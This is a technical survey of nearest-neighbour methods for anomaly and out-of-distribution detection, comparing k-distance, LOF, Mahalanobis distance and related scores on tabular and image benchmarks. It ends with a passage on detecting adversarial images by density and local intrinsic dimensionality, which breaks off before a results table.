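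In this preprint, the k-distance significantly outperformed 14 other methods, and no other method outperformed as many. Its mean AUROC was 76.9%, compared with 63.0% for LOF and 77.3% for the extended isolation forest, a variant that splits the data along slanted lines. The k-distance did well overall because it performed at least decently on most datasets, whereas LOF and similar methods worked well on only about a quarter of them.

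The version that Bouman, Bukhsh and Heskes published in 2024 reverses the order at the top. It covers 33 methods, uses k = 5, 8 and so on up to 29, and drops two datasets on which nearly every method was close to guessing. The extended isolation forest now has the most significant wins, with 14. The datasets again fall into a "local" group and a "global" group, with one in neither:

| Method | Mean AUROC, all 50 datasets | 17 local | 32 global |
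|---|---|---|---|
| Extended isolation forest | 77.0% | 64.6% | 84.9% |
| k-distance | 74.5% | 72.2% | 77.0% |
| Average distance to k neighbours | 74.1% | 73.7% | 75.5% |
| LOF, highest over k from 5 to 30 | 64.3% | 70.8% | 61.5% |
| LOF, AUROC averaged over k | 61.7% | 69.5% | 58.0% |

Taking each point's highest LOF over a range of k, as Breunig and colleagues advised, helps a little, but LOF still does slightly worse than the average distance, even in the local group. It beats the k-distance by more than about one percentage point on only three of the 17 datasets: aloi (74% against 58%), letter (87% against 81%) and speech (53% against 48%).

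LOF did not differ significantly from the average distance in the local group, nor did the extended isolation forest from the k-distance in the global group. Because the test compares 33 methods in pairs, only large and consistent differences reach significance.

The grouping is also partly circular, because Bouman and colleagues sorted the datasets by which methods did well on them. They had one independent check, a pair of handwriting datasets that earlier researchers had built, one to contain local anomalies and the other global ones. Each fell into the expected group. On the global one, the k-distance scored 98% and LOF 72%. On the local one, both scored 98%, so comparing points with their neighbours gave no benefit even there. In a later summary, Bouman and colleagues add that the division largely matches whether the normal data form several clusters or one.

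### Masking, duplicates and the choice of k

Much of the extended isolation forest's lead over the k-distance in the 2024 results comes from one dataset, http, which records web connections, some of them attacks. The extended isolation forest has an AUROC of 99% on it, while the k-distance has 15%, far worse than guessing. Without this dataset, the gap between their mean AUROCs would shrink from 2.5 percentage points to about 0.8.

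The attacks in the http dataset are mostly copies of one another. For the preprint, Bouman and colleagues removed duplicate rows, which cut the number of attacks from 2,211 to 72. The published version doesn't mention this step and lists all 2,211. An attack with more than k exact copies has a k-distance of zero, the lowest possible outlier score. The two versions also differ in some of their datasets and values of k, so duplicates may not explain the whole change in ranking. If real attackers repeat themselves, removing duplicates makes the k-distance look better than it would be in practice.

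A larger k can overcome masking if it exceeds the number of anomalies in the cluster. The optdigits dataset has 5,216 handwritten digits, of which 150 count as outliers. With k no higher than 29, the k-distance scored 48% in the 2024 study. It scored 84% in Gu and colleagues' tests. If they set k to 3% of the sample, as they did in their synthetic tests, k was 156, just enough to reach past the other 149 outliers. The average distance, which usually scores close to the k-distance, scored only 54% in the same tests, probably because most of the 156 neighbours were still other outliers.

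LOF is even more vulnerable, because it can miss a group of anomalies that isn't tight. The breastw dataset has 683 tissue samples, of which 239 are cancerous. The k-distance scores 98% on it and LOF 40%. A likely reason is that the cancerous samples vary a lot and so lie far apart, but their neighbours are mostly cancerous too and have equally low densities, as with the four loose points. Bouman and colleagues suspect that masking also explains why their results disagree with a 2016 comparison by Campos and colleagues, which ranked LOF among the best methods on a few datasets with a low percentage of anomalies.

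### When comparison with neighbours helps

LOF differs from the k-distance in several ways at once, since it averages and smooths distances as well as comparing them. Gu and colleagues also ran a cleaner test. They took the root-mean-square distance to the k nearest neighbours, which is their general formula with q = 2, and tried it both alone and relative to the same score for the neighbours. These are the AUROCs on six datasets:

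| Dataset | Features | Distance alone | Relative to neighbours | LOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gisette | 4,970 | 56.9% | 70.5% | 67.5% |
| isolet | 617 | 68.0% | 76.5% | 73.3% |
| letter (another version) | 617 | 71.5% | 81.0% | 78.5% |
| madelon | 500 | 56.1% | 55.5% | 54.5% |
| ionosphere | 33 | 98.2% | 93.7% | 94.5% |
| cancer | 30 | 97.7% | 69.4% | 81.0% |

The comparison raised the score by 8 to 14 points on the first three datasets and lowered it by 28 on the last. Gu and colleagues relate this to the number of features, but six datasets are too few to be confident of that, and madelon showed no gain despite its 500 features. The comparison also helped only where distance alone did poorly. The isolation forest scored between 50% and 56% on the first three datasets, which Gu and colleagues attribute to its random splits leaving out many of the features.

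LOF did less well in their broader tests. On the 23 real datasets, it was the only method whose results clearly differed from the rest. It failed on 60.2% of the synthetic datasets, more than either neighbour-distance method, while the isolation forest failed on 55.2%.

### What theory guarantees for neighbour distances

Gu and colleagues also proved when neighbour distances separate anomalies from normal points. Their general formula estimates a quantity called distance-to-measure. Let R_t(x) be the radius of the smallest ball around x that holds a share t of the whole distribution. Then

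d(x) = ((1/m) × ∫ R_t(x)^q dt, for t from 0 to m)^(1/q),

where m corresponds to k/n. With q = 1, this is the average distance from x to the nearest share m of the distribution.

They assume that a share ε of the data is anomalous and that a gap of at least η separates the anomalous region from the normal one. They also assume that the normal region is bounded and that a ball of radius r around a normal point x holds at least a fraction a(x) r^b of the normal data, where b is the intrinsic dimension and a(x) is smaller near the edge of the region. A further condition rules out empty shells just around the balls. The anomalies can be arranged in any way, including all in one place.

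With q = 1, the argument is short. A ball around an anomaly with a radius below η contains no normal data, so it holds at most a share ε of the distribution. Every R_t with t > ε is therefore at least η, and so

d(anomaly) ≥ (1 − ε/m) η.

This is useful only if m > ε, which means that k must exceed the expected number of anomalies. For a normal point, the lower limit on the data in each ball gives

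d(x) ≤ (b/(b + 1)) × (m / (a(x)(1 − ε)))^(1/b).

Suppose normal data fill a square with sides of length 1, ε is 2% and m is 5%. Then d is at most 0.085 deep inside the square, 0.120 beside an edge and 0.170 at a corner. If the gap is 0.25, every anomaly has a d of at least 0.15, so it outranks all normal points except perhaps some near the corners. In general, the theorem implies that only normal points near the edge of their region can outrank an anomaly.

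With real data, d also has sampling error. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error at every point in the sample is at most Cα(α + √m), where C depends on the distribution and

α² = (4/(n − 1)) × (ln(2(n − 1)) + ln(8n/δ)).

For δ = 5%, the bound is 0.14C with 1,000 points and 0.003C with a million. The bound for 1,000 points is as large as the distances in the example unless C is small, so the theorem explains why the method works but guarantees little for a table of ordinary size. It also guarantees little for local anomalies, because their a(x) is small and d can be large in a loose normal cluster. The bound doesn't depend on the number of coordinates, though the corresponding bound for new inputs does.

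### Labels and scaling

Many benchmarks take a classification dataset and treat its largest class as normal and a smaller class as anomalous. The smaller class can be more compact, which contradicts the idea that anomalies are scattered. Bouman and colleagues found three datasets on which no method had an AUROC above 60% but some fell below 40%, and reversed the labels. This turns an AUROC of 33% into 67% without changing the detector. *A Revealing Large-Scale Evaluation of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms* lists the choice of anomalous class, the split between training and test data, and the choice of settings among the inconsistencies that make published comparisons ambiguous.

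Scaling matters too, and anomalies can distort it. Suppose a feature takes the values 1 to 9 and a mistyped 1,000. The standard deviation is about 298, so dividing by it shrinks the range of the nine ordinary values to 0.03, and the feature barely affects the distances between them. The interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the data, is 4.5, and dividing by it gives those nine values a range of 1.8. Bouman and colleagues scaled by the interquartile range for this reason.

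### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues (2026) argue in *MacrOData* that the standard benchmark, ADBench, favours the k-distance. Several quite different methods lead on its 57 datasets, and all of them in effect treat outliers as normal points plus random noise in every feature. Ding and colleagues conclude that ADBench contains mostly global outliers of this kind. The evidence is indirect because it rests on which methods succeeded, but it fits the k-distance's strong results elsewhere. In *A Theory of the Mechanics of Information* (2025), which mixes four types of artificial anomaly in each dataset, neighbour distance was still among the top three established methods by AUROC, at 88%.

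*MacrOData* has 2,446 datasets: 790 with real anomalies such as frauds and faults, 856 made from classification data, and 800 synthetic. Ding and colleagues ranked 14 methods by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is larger when a method has few false alarms among its highest scores. A lower rank is better. LOF had an average rank of 6.20, the k-distance 6.68 and the average squared distance 6.12. The isolation forest, a leader in the earlier studies, did worse, at 9.56. On the public leaderboard, the k-distance is slightly ahead of LOF, at 6.22 against 6.41.

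LOF probably recovered partly because the methods learned only from normal points, so anomalies could not mask one another in the reference set. The datasets also differ, so this isn't a direct test, but it suggests that LOF's poor record on polluted tables shouldn't count heavily against it when the reference data are clean.

Both scores trailed newer methods. OutFormer, which *From Zero to Hero* (2026) introduced, had the best average rank, 4.84. It is a neural network trained in advance on artificial datasets, and it scores new rows by comparing them with a sample of normal ones, without further training. Some of the researchers who built OutFormer also built the benchmark. An older method, which averages many mixtures of bell curves, came close at 4.88 but ran much more slowly. Ding and colleagues still recommend LOF for machines without a graphics processor, and *How Far Can Untrained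 Neural Networks Go in Anomaly Detection?* (2026) still counts LOF and neighbour distance as competitive baselines.

Labels and context can improve detection more than a better score. A standard classifier trained on labelled anomalies consistently beat OutFormer on the real datasets in *MacrOData*. In *ReTabAD*, Yoon et al. (2026) added written descriptions to 20 tables and found that language models detected anomalies better with this context. Scores based only on distances between rows of numbers can't use what the columns mean.

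## Nearest-neighbour distance for out-of-distribution images

A detector for images can use the features of a trained network, which already reflect much of what the pictures show, whereas a detector for tables has to work with whatever columns the data have. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) applied the k-distance to such network features in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, and also tested LOF on them. Their k-distance method has become a standard baseline for finding OOD images.

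### From an image to a decision

The method is post-hoc, meaning that it uses an already trained classifier and doesn't change it. It has four steps:

1. Run every training image through the network and store the feature vector from the layer just before the output.
2. Divide each vector by its own length, so that all of them have length 1.
3. Treat a new image the same way and find its k-distance to the stored vectors.
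4. Flag the image if its k-distance is above a threshold that 95% of normal images stay below.

Setting the threshold requires only normal images, so nobody has to guess what the OOD images will look like.

After the second step, every vector ends on the surface of a sphere, and the distance between two vectors depends only on the angle θ between them:

distance² = 2 − 2 cos θ.

The Euclidean distance between two unit vectors grows with the angle between them, from 0.35 at 20° to 1 at 60°. *OODD* (2025) notes that ranking images by this distance is therefore equivalent to ranking them by cosine similarity, which is faster to compute.

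### Mahalanobis distance and SSD+

The main alternative was Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input lies from the centre of the nearest class. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, give the usual version. Let φ(x) be the feature vector of x and μ_c the average feature vector of class c. A single covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, records how widely the features vary around the class averages in each direction. The distance to class c is

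(φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c),

and the score is the smallest of these over all classes. In effect, the formula divides the squared deviation in each direction by the variance in that direction and adds up the results. If the variance is 4 in one direction and 0.25 in another, a deviation of 2 adds 1 in the first case and 16 in the second.

Mahalanobis distance treats every class as a Gaussian cloud of the same shape. If a class consists of two separate clumps, such as airplanes on the ground and airplanes in the sky, its average may lie in the empty space between them. An out-of-distribution image that lands there gets a Mahalanobis distance near zero, but its k-distance is large because no training images are nearby. Sun and colleagues ran a statistical test on their features and found that the classes were not normally distributed.

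Mahalanobis distance has an advantage over the k-distance because it uses the covariance matrix to give less weight to the directions of the feature space with the most variance. These directions dominate ordinary distance, but *SSD* (Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal, 2021) found them the least useful for separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different classes, when it tested one direction at a time.

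Sehwag and colleagues also changed how the network learns. Their SSD+ uses supervised contrastive training, which pulls the feature vectors of images from the same class together and pushes those of images from different classes apart. Ordinary training only requires the final layer to pick the right class. SSD+ then scales the vectors to length 1 and scores an image by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest cluster.

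### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Sun and colleagues compared the scores on networks trained each way. For CIFAR-10, they used a ResNet-18 with 512 features, k = 50 and five sets of OOD images. For ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes, they used a ResNet-50 with 2,048 features, k = 1,000 and four sets of OOD images. The Energy score in the table combines the classifier's raw outputs for all classes into one number, without measuring distance.

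| Normal data | Training | Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | Energy | 38.02% | 93.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | Mahalanobis | 37.94% | 86.50% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | k-distance | 29.15% | 94.55% |
| CIFAR-10 | Contrastive | SSD+ | 16.52% | 97.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Contrastive | k-distance | 11.07% | 97.93% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | Energy | 58.41% | 86.17% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | Mahalanobis | 87.43% | 55.47% |
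| ImageNet | Ordinary | k-distance | 54.68% | 84.37% |
| ImageNet | Contrastive | SSD+ | 63.24% | 80.09% |
| ImageNet | Contrastive | k-distance | 38.47% | 90.91% |

The k-distance had the lowest average FPR95 in every group, but the results varied widely between collections. On CIFAR-10 with ordinary training, Mahalanobis distance had a lower FPR95 than the k-distance on three of the five collections, including SVHN's house numbers, where it accepted 9% of the images and the k-distance accepted 28%. Its average was worse because it did poorly on the other two collections. It accepted 84% of the scenes in Places365, for example, compared with 48% for the k-distance.

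With ordinary training, the ImageNet result is much weaker. The k-distance has a lower AUROC than Energy, and its slightly better FPR95 comes entirely from one collection, close-up photographs of textures, where it accepted 11% of the images and Energy accepted 54%. The k-distance did worse on each of the other three collections, with an average FPR95 of 69% against 60% for Energy.

Contrastive training lowered the k-distance's FPR95 to 38.47%, but the Energy result comes from the network with ordinary training, so the comparison doesn't show that the k-distance is better. Müller and Hein later ran both methods on a contrastively trained ResNet-50, with a partly different set of OOD images. Energy had an FPR95 of 47.3% and the k-distance 47.0%, so much of the k-distance's apparent advantage probably came from the training.

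### The comparison with the local outlier factor

Sun and colleagues ran LOF with k = 50 on the contrastively trained CIFAR-10 features. It had an FPR95 of 40.06% and an AUROC of 93.47%, compared with 11.07% and 97.93% for the k-distance. LOF had the second-highest AUROC of the six methods in this test, well above the isolation forest's 76.98%.

A good AUROC with a poor FPR95 suggests that LOF ranked most images sensibly but gave high scores to a minority of normal ones. The threshold must accept 95% of normal images, so if a few percent of them have high scores, the threshold rises and many OOD images are accepted too.

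One possible reason is that LOF's comparison with the neighbours makes detection worse here. Suppose a normal image lies in a very tight part of its class, with a k-distance of 0.15 where its neighbours have 0.10. An OOD image lies between two classes and has a k-distance of 0.60, but its nearest neighbours are stray training images that are themselves isolated, with k-distances of 0.50. Without LOF's smoothing, the ratio of an image's k-distance to its neighbours' is 1.5 for the normal image and 1.2 for the OOD one, so the normal image is wrongly ranked as the stronger outlier even though its k-distance is much smaller. Contrastive training also makes all the classes compact, so there may be little difference in density for LOF to correct.

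Hubs may add to the problem, because an error in a hub's density affects the LOF of many other images. *GICDM* examines ImageNet pictures using features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels. It finds that the top 1% of images appear in neighbour lists more than four times as often as average, and that another 10% never appear in a list of five neighbours.

The test may also have disadvantaged LOF. Sun and colleagues chose k = 50 because it suited the k-distance, and it is unclear whether they scaled the features to length 1 for LOF. LOF can work well on image features in other tasks. *SoftPatch+* uses it to clean a contaminated reference set of small image patches from factory inspection, where different kinds of patches form clusters of very different density. LOF did better on this task than the other density measures tested.

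### Why feature length matters

Scaling the vectors to length 1 lowered the FPR95 by 61.05 percentage points on the contrastively trained ImageNet network. Without scaling, the detector therefore accepted about 99% of OOD images, which is worse than chance, since a random score that accepts 95% of normal images also accepts 95% of OOD ones.

Sun and colleagues explain that normal images tended to have longer feature vectors than OOD images, and long vectors can be far apart even when they point in similar directions. Suppose the reference set is (8, 6) and (3, 4), and k = 1. A normal image at (12, 5) is 4.1 from its nearest neighbour, while an OOD image at (0, 3) is only 3.2 from its own. After scaling every vector to length 1, the distances are 0.25 and 0.63, so the OOD image correctly looks more unusual.

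Normal images don't always have longer vectors. Müller and Hein found that length varies greatly between classes and between networks. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for networks that predict the properties of materials, tried length alone as a score and got an average AUROC of 50.0%, the same as guessing. Scaling may therefore discard useful evidence in some networks, but it stops length from dominating the distance.

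The same step greatly improves Mahalanobis distance. Müller and Hein found that, without scaling, images with short feature vectors got low outlier scores whether they were normal or not. Pictures of a single colour often produce such vectors, so the detector could miss some of the easiest OOD images. On one network, it failed 14 of 17 tests with simple artificial images before scaling and passed all 17 after it.

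### Choosing k and reducing the reference set

Sun and colleagues tried ten values of k from 1 to 5,000 and used a separate validation procedure to choose k = 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. The best value can differ even for the same dataset. *MahaVar* (2026), which runs the k-distance as a baseline, uses k = 3 for CIFAR-10 and k = 1 for CIFAR-100. Averaging the distances to all k neighbours worked about as well as using the k-th alone.

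On ImageNet, using a random 1% of the reference set and reducing k from 1,000 to 10 raised the FPR95 only from 38.47% to 39.18%. The kNN density formula explains the small change, because the k-distance at a given density depends on k and the reference set size n only through the ratio k/n. Since 10 out of 12,000 is the same fraction as 1,000 out of 1.2 million, the k-distance stays about the same.

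The smaller sample makes the estimate noisier, but if the features vary in 20 directions, the k-distance is off by only about 2%.

If k stayed at 1,000, the result would be very different. A 1% sample has only about 12 images of each class, so an image's 1,000 nearest neighbours would have to come from more than 80 classes, and the distance to the thousandth would give little information about the image's own surroundings.

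The search takes fairly little time. Sun and colleagues used Faiss, a library for fast neighbour search, and measured 10.47 milliseconds per image with the full reference set. Scores that need only the classifier's outputs took 7.04 milliseconds, so the search added about 3.4 milliseconds. With the 1% sample, it added no measurable time. SSD+ took 28.31 milliseconds.

Memory can be a bigger problem. At four bytes per number, 1.2 million vectors of 2,048 features take up about 10 gigabytes, and a 1% sample about 100 megabytes. For larger collections, approximate search finds neighbours that are probably among the nearest without comparing the new image with every stored vector. Sun and colleagues point out that it can search billions of images in milliseconds.

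Subsampling is hard to avoid when a detector scores each part of an image separately, because every location in every training image has its own feature vector. In *Far Away in the Deep Space*, Galesso, Argus and Brox (2022) looked for unfamiliar objects in street scenes, such as animals on the road. They kept 100,000 training vectors and scored each location in a new image by its average distance to the three nearest.

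Their results also depended heavily on the network. Average precision is high when the top-scoring locations are mostly true anomalies. On one set of real road photographs, it was 27.8% with features from a ResNet-50 and 79.5% with features from a vision transformer, a network that relates all parts of an image to one another.

### What the theorem proves

Sun and colleagues justify the method with a theorem that connects the k-distance to Bayes' rule. Suppose a share ε of incoming images is OOD. Let p(z) be the density of normal images at the feature vector z and q(z) the density of OOD images. The probability that an image at z is normal is

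(1 − ε) p(z) / ((1 − ε) p(z) + ε q(z)).

The Bayes rule accepts the image if this probability is at least some chosen level β. The theorem assumes that OOD images are equally likely everywhere outside the dense regions of normal data, so that q(z) is a constant c there. The rule then accepts an image exactly when p(z) is at least

t = βεc / ((1 − β)(1 − ε)).

With ε = 10%, c = 0.9 and β = 0.5, the cut-off t is 0.1. If the normal density at an image is 0.05, the image has a probability of 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.09), or one third, of being normal, so the rule rejects it.

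We don't know p(z), so the theorem replaces it with the kNN density estimate. The vectors have m features but lie on the surface of a sphere, which has one dimension fewer. The estimate is therefore

f(z) = k / (n c_b r_k^(m−1)),

where c_b is a constant. It is at least t exactly when

r_k ≤ (k / (n c_b t))^(1/(m−1)).

So a threshold on the k-distance makes the same decisions as the Bayes rule computed from the estimated density. This equivalence is exact, but it comes only from rearranging the formula, so it would hold even for a tiny or unrepresentative reference set whose density estimate was badly wrong.

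Sun and colleagues rely on Zhao and Lai's bound for accuracy, in which the error shrinks in proportion to (k/n)^(1/(m−1)) + k^(−1/2). In their ImageNet settings, k is 1,000, n is 1.2 million and m − 1 is 2,047, so the second term is 0.03 but the first is 0.997. The first term is 1 when k equals n, so 1.2 million images barely reduce it. Even with 20 dimensions in place of 2,047, it would be 0.70. The method's practical success must come from how well the distances rank images, which the bound doesn't address.

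The theorem also no longer applies if OOD images cluster, as pictures of an unfamiliar species of bird probably would near the known birds.

### Where the k-distance stands in current benchmarks

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* dates from 2022, and later tests on ImageNet are less favourable to its method. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compares about 40 methods under the same conditions. It separates near-OOD images, which are hard to tell from the training data, from far-OOD images, which are easier. For CIFAR-10, the near-OOD images include CIFAR-100's animals and everyday objects, and the far-OOD images include handwritten digits. ImageNet's 1,000 varied classes make similarity hard to judge by eye, so Zhang and colleagues grouped the out-of-distribution collections by how well detectors performed on them.

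The table shows AUROCs for near-OOD and then far-OOD images. All the networks had ordinary training. Confidence is the probability that the classifier gives to its top class. ASH removes the smaller feature values before computing a score from the classifier's outputs.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 200 classes | ImageNet, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 88.0% / 90.7% | 83.3% / 90.1% | 76.0% / 85.2% |
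| Mahalanobis | 84.2% / 89.7% | 61.9% / 74.7% | 55.4% / 74.3% |
| k-distance | 90.6% / 93.0% | 81.6% / 93.2% | 71.1% / 90.2% |
| ASH | 75.3% / 78.5% | 82.4% / 93.9% | 78.2% / 95.7% |

On CIFAR-10, the k-distance was the best post-hoc method for near-OOD images and the second best for far-OOD ones. On the full ImageNet, it ranked 15th of 19 for near-OOD images, below plain confidence. This is probably because 1,000 classes leave few large gaps between them, so an image from a new class lies close to some training images, even though the classifier may give several classes similar probabilities. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no method is best in every case.

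*COMBOOD* (2026) calls the k-distance the best post-hoc method in OpenOOD for both near-OOD and far-OOD images, but it isn't the best in the ImageNet results above. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) makes the more defensible claim that the k-distance is among the strongest distance-based methods.

Müller and Hein's larger comparison covers 44 ImageNet models and five OOD collections. The average FPR95 was 52.7% for confidence, 48.9% for the k-distance and 42.5% for ordinary Mahalanobis distance. Scaling the features to length 1 lowered the average for Mahalanobis distance to 34.9%, and this version beat the k-distance on all 44 models.

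This largely reverses the 2022 result. Sun and colleagues had argued that real features don't fit the Gaussian assumption. Müller and Hein agree that this is a problem, but find that scaling makes the fit much better. Once the fit is good enough, Mahalanobis distance probably benefits from giving less weight to the directions in which normal images vary most.

Which distance does better still depends heavily on the details of training. When Sun and colleagues tested the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the k-distance had a lower FPR95 than unscaled Mahalanobis distance on all four collections. Müller and Hein tested several versions of the same architecture. On one, unscaled Mahalanobis distance had an FPR95 of 25.7% and the k-distance had 54.3%. On another, which differed only in its training, the figures were 54.2% and 47.5%.

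### Variants from 2025 and 2026

*Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) keeps the k-distance but tries to stop a few high-variance directions from dominating it. The method splits each feature vector into a principal part, which covers the main directions of variation, and a residual part, which covers the rest. For each part, it computes the k-distance, subtracts the average k-distance for normal images and divides by the standard deviation of those distances. The final score is a weighted average of the two results.

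For example, suppose normal images have k-distances of 0.50 ± 0.10 in the principal part and 0.05 ± 0.01 in the residual part, and an OOD image has 0.55 and 0.09. Its standardized scores are 0.5 and 4, so the residual part clearly identifies it as OOD. Without the split, the residual increase of 0.04 would be hidden by the principal part's much larger variation.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) instead measures an image's k-distance to each class separately, using the classifier's raw outputs as the feature vector. The score is the smallest of these distances minus the average of the others. An image at distances 1, 5 and 6 from three classes scores −4.5 because it is much closer to one class than to the others. An image at distances 3, 3.5 and 4 scores −0.75, which makes it more likely to be out-of-distribution.

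Neither method corrects for local density. *Local Density-Based Anomaly Score Normalization for Domain Generalization* proposes a normalization for machine sounds that is the recent method most similar to LOF. It can measure the density around a reference point from the K nearest neighbours, or from all reference points with weights that fall quickly with distance. It then either divides the anomaly score by the local distance scale or subtracts that scale from the score.

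Suppose a new recording is 0.30 from a reference point in a tight region, where neighbours are typically 0.10 apart, and 0.40 from one in a loose region, where they are typically 0.40 apart. Dividing each distance by the local spacing gives 3 and 1, and subtracting the spacing gives 0.20 and 0. Either way, the recording matches the loose region and looks normal. Image benchmarks such as CIFAR-10 have the same number of training images in every class, so correcting for local spacing may help less on them.

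Other methods combine similarity to neighbours with the classifier's outputs. NNGuide multiplies the Energy score by the average similarity to the nearest training images, giving more weight to neighbours that the classifier is confident about. In Müller and Hein's comparison, its average FPR95 was 44.8%, better than Energy (53.0%) or the k-distance (48.9%) alone.

### Unfamiliar images that the classifier gets right

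An image can be far from the training data and still be easy to classify. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) applied the method of Sun and colleagues to radar images of vehicles. They trained networks on simulated images with heavy random noise added, and set the threshold to accept 99% of such images.

The detector correctly flagged every photograph of a household object and every image of pure noise. But it also flagged between 48% and 92% of the simulated images without the added noise, depending on the network, although the networks still classified these very accurately. It flagged only 16% to 32% of the real radar images taken from similar angles, even though the networks made more mistakes on those images. The k-distance measured how unfamiliar the images were, and unfamiliarity was a poor guide to whether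 the classifier would be wrong.

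## Detecting adversarial images from their neighbours

Adversarial images look familiar to a person, but the classifier gets them wrong. Neighbours can help detect such an image only if the change that fools the classifier also moves the image's feature vector somewhere unusual. Most work on this idea dates from 2017 to 2023. The main results come from gray-box tests, and attackers who know about the detector can often evade it.

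### Where adversarial images lie

The usual hypothesis is that adversarial images lie just outside the regions where training data lie. Researchers often picture natural images as lying on a manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than an image has pixels. Moving along this surface turns one natural image into another and can change what the picture shows. An adversarial change does not change what the picture shows, so Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, assume that it must move the image off the surface.

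Several accounts of the geometry are compatible with this, and they suggest different things about density. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* proposed that adversarial images lie in small, scattered pockets of low probability. Their density should then be low, but a density estimate can smooth over a very narrow pocket. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks respond almost linearly to their inputs, which would make the adversarial regions broad and continuous. Density should then keep falling as the attacker moves further from the original image. In 2016, Tanay and Griffin proposed that the boundary between two classes runs very close to the data. A tiny step is then enough to cross it, and density may hardly fall.

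The hypothesis may also be wrong for some images. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Characterize Adversarial Subspaces*, sketch a case in which an adversarial image lies on the manifold while a normal image lies far from the rest of the data. A density score would misclassify both.

### Kernel density in feature space

Feinman and colleagues tested the hypothesis with a kernel density estimate in the last hidden layer of the network. If the network assigns an image x to class t, the score is

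K(x) = sum of exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(x_i)‖² / σ²) over the training images x_i of class t,

where φ(x) is the feature vector and σ sets the width of the window. With σ = 1, a training image at distance 1 adds 0.37 to the sum and one at distance 3 adds only 0.0001. The sum covers only the predicted class, so if the network calls a cat a truck, the detector checks whether the image lies among the trucks.

They expected this to work when the image lands far from the wrong class, and less well when it lies close to both classes, near the boundary between them. For that case they added a measure of the network's uncertainty. They ran the image through the network 50 times, each time with a random half of certain units switched off, and measured how much the answers varied. An image in a pocket of the wrong class, well away from the boundary, would be hard to detect with either measure.

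The attacks in their tests recur in most later work:

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel by the same small amount, in the direction that increases the network's error.
- The basic iterative method (BIM) does this in many smaller steps. BIM-a stops as soon as the network makes a mistake, while BIM-b continues well beyond that point.
- The saliency-map attack (JSMA) makes large changes to a few pixels.
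- The Carlini–Wagner attack (CW) searches for the smallest change that works.

On CIFAR-10, the attacked image had a lower density than the original in 70% of cases for FGSM, 76% for BIM-a, 92% for CW and 99% for BIM-b. The difference between the two versions of BIM fits the idea that density falls as the attacker moves the image further. Uncertainty alone isn't enough to detect BIM-b, because only 4% of its images made the network less certain than the originals did, even though nearly all of them lay in sparser regions.

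A real detector doesn't have the original image for comparison, so these percentages aren't detection rates. It has to separate attacked images from all normal ones, whose densities vary. Combining density and uncertainty gave an AUROC over all attacks of 92.6% on MNIST (handwritten digits), 90.2% on SVHN and 85.5% on CIFAR-10. For FGSM on CIFAR-10, it was only 72.2%. The normal images in these tests included copies with random noise, so the detector also had to avoid flagging harmless changes.

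### Why Ma and colleagues turned to dimension

Ma and colleagues objected that two points can have the same density but very different surroundings. In their illustration, a normal point and an adversarial one each have 50 nearby neighbours at a mean distance of 0.19, and a kernel density of 0.92. But the estimated local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is 1.53 at the normal point and 4.36 at the adversarial one.

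The k-distance might do even worse here. If the number of neighbours grew with distance exactly as those LID values imply, the furthest of the 50 would be about 0.31 from the normal point and 0.23 from the adversarial one, so the k-distance would rank the normal point as more unusual.

Ma and colleagues give two reasons to expect adversarial images to have a high LID. An attacker can change every pixel, and so can move an image in far more directions than natural images vary in. The neighbours of the resulting image also tend to come from more than one class, and together they span more dimensions than any one class does.

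LID also rises for a simpler geometric reason: moving a point off the data lengthens its shortest neighbour distances most, so the distances become more nearly equal, as they are in high dimensions. Suppose a point on a line has neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4, which gives an estimated LID of 1.44. If we lift the point 1 unit off the line, the distances become 1.41, 2.24 and 4.12, and the estimate rises to 1.78. If we lift it 4 units, they become 4.12, 4.47 and 5.66, and the estimate is 5.44. The first lift raises the k-distance by 3% and the LID estimate by 24%, so LID responds more strongly than k-distance to a small step off the data, but the LID estimate is also noisy, which offsets some of that advantage.

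### The LID detector

Ma and colleagues train their detector as follows:

1. Take a batch of 100 normal images.
2. Make an adversarial copy and a noisy copy of each, with changes of the same size.
3. Run all three versions through the network. At each layer, find each image's k nearest neighbours among the 100 normal images and estimate its LID from their distances. They used k = 20 for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and k = 30 for SVHN.
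4. Collect the estimates, one per layer, into a list. The CIFAR-10 network had 26 layers by their count, so each image gets 26 numbers.
5. Train a logistic regression, a simple classifier that weights and adds the numbers, to separate adversarial images from normal and noisy ones.

To check a new image, the detector compares it with a batch of normal training images in the same way. Small batches make the search faster but the neighbours less local. A batch of 100 CIFAR-10 images has only about ten from each class, so the 20 nearest neighbours must come from at least two classes.

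The detector may largely be measuring whether an image lies between two classes. If the network's final layer, which outputs a probability for each class, gives each training image a probability near 100% for its own class, then a normal image with a probability of 98% is about 0.03 from ten images of its own class and 1.4 from the next ten. Its LID is about 0.5. An adversarial image with probabilities of 60% for the wrong class and 40% for the right one is 0.57 from ten images of the wrong class and 0.85 from ten of the right one, so its LID is about 4.9. In Ma and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, LID separated adversarial images best at the final layer, and the early layers were of little use.

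The table compares the AUROC of kernel density and LID. Each detector was trained on the attack it was tested on.

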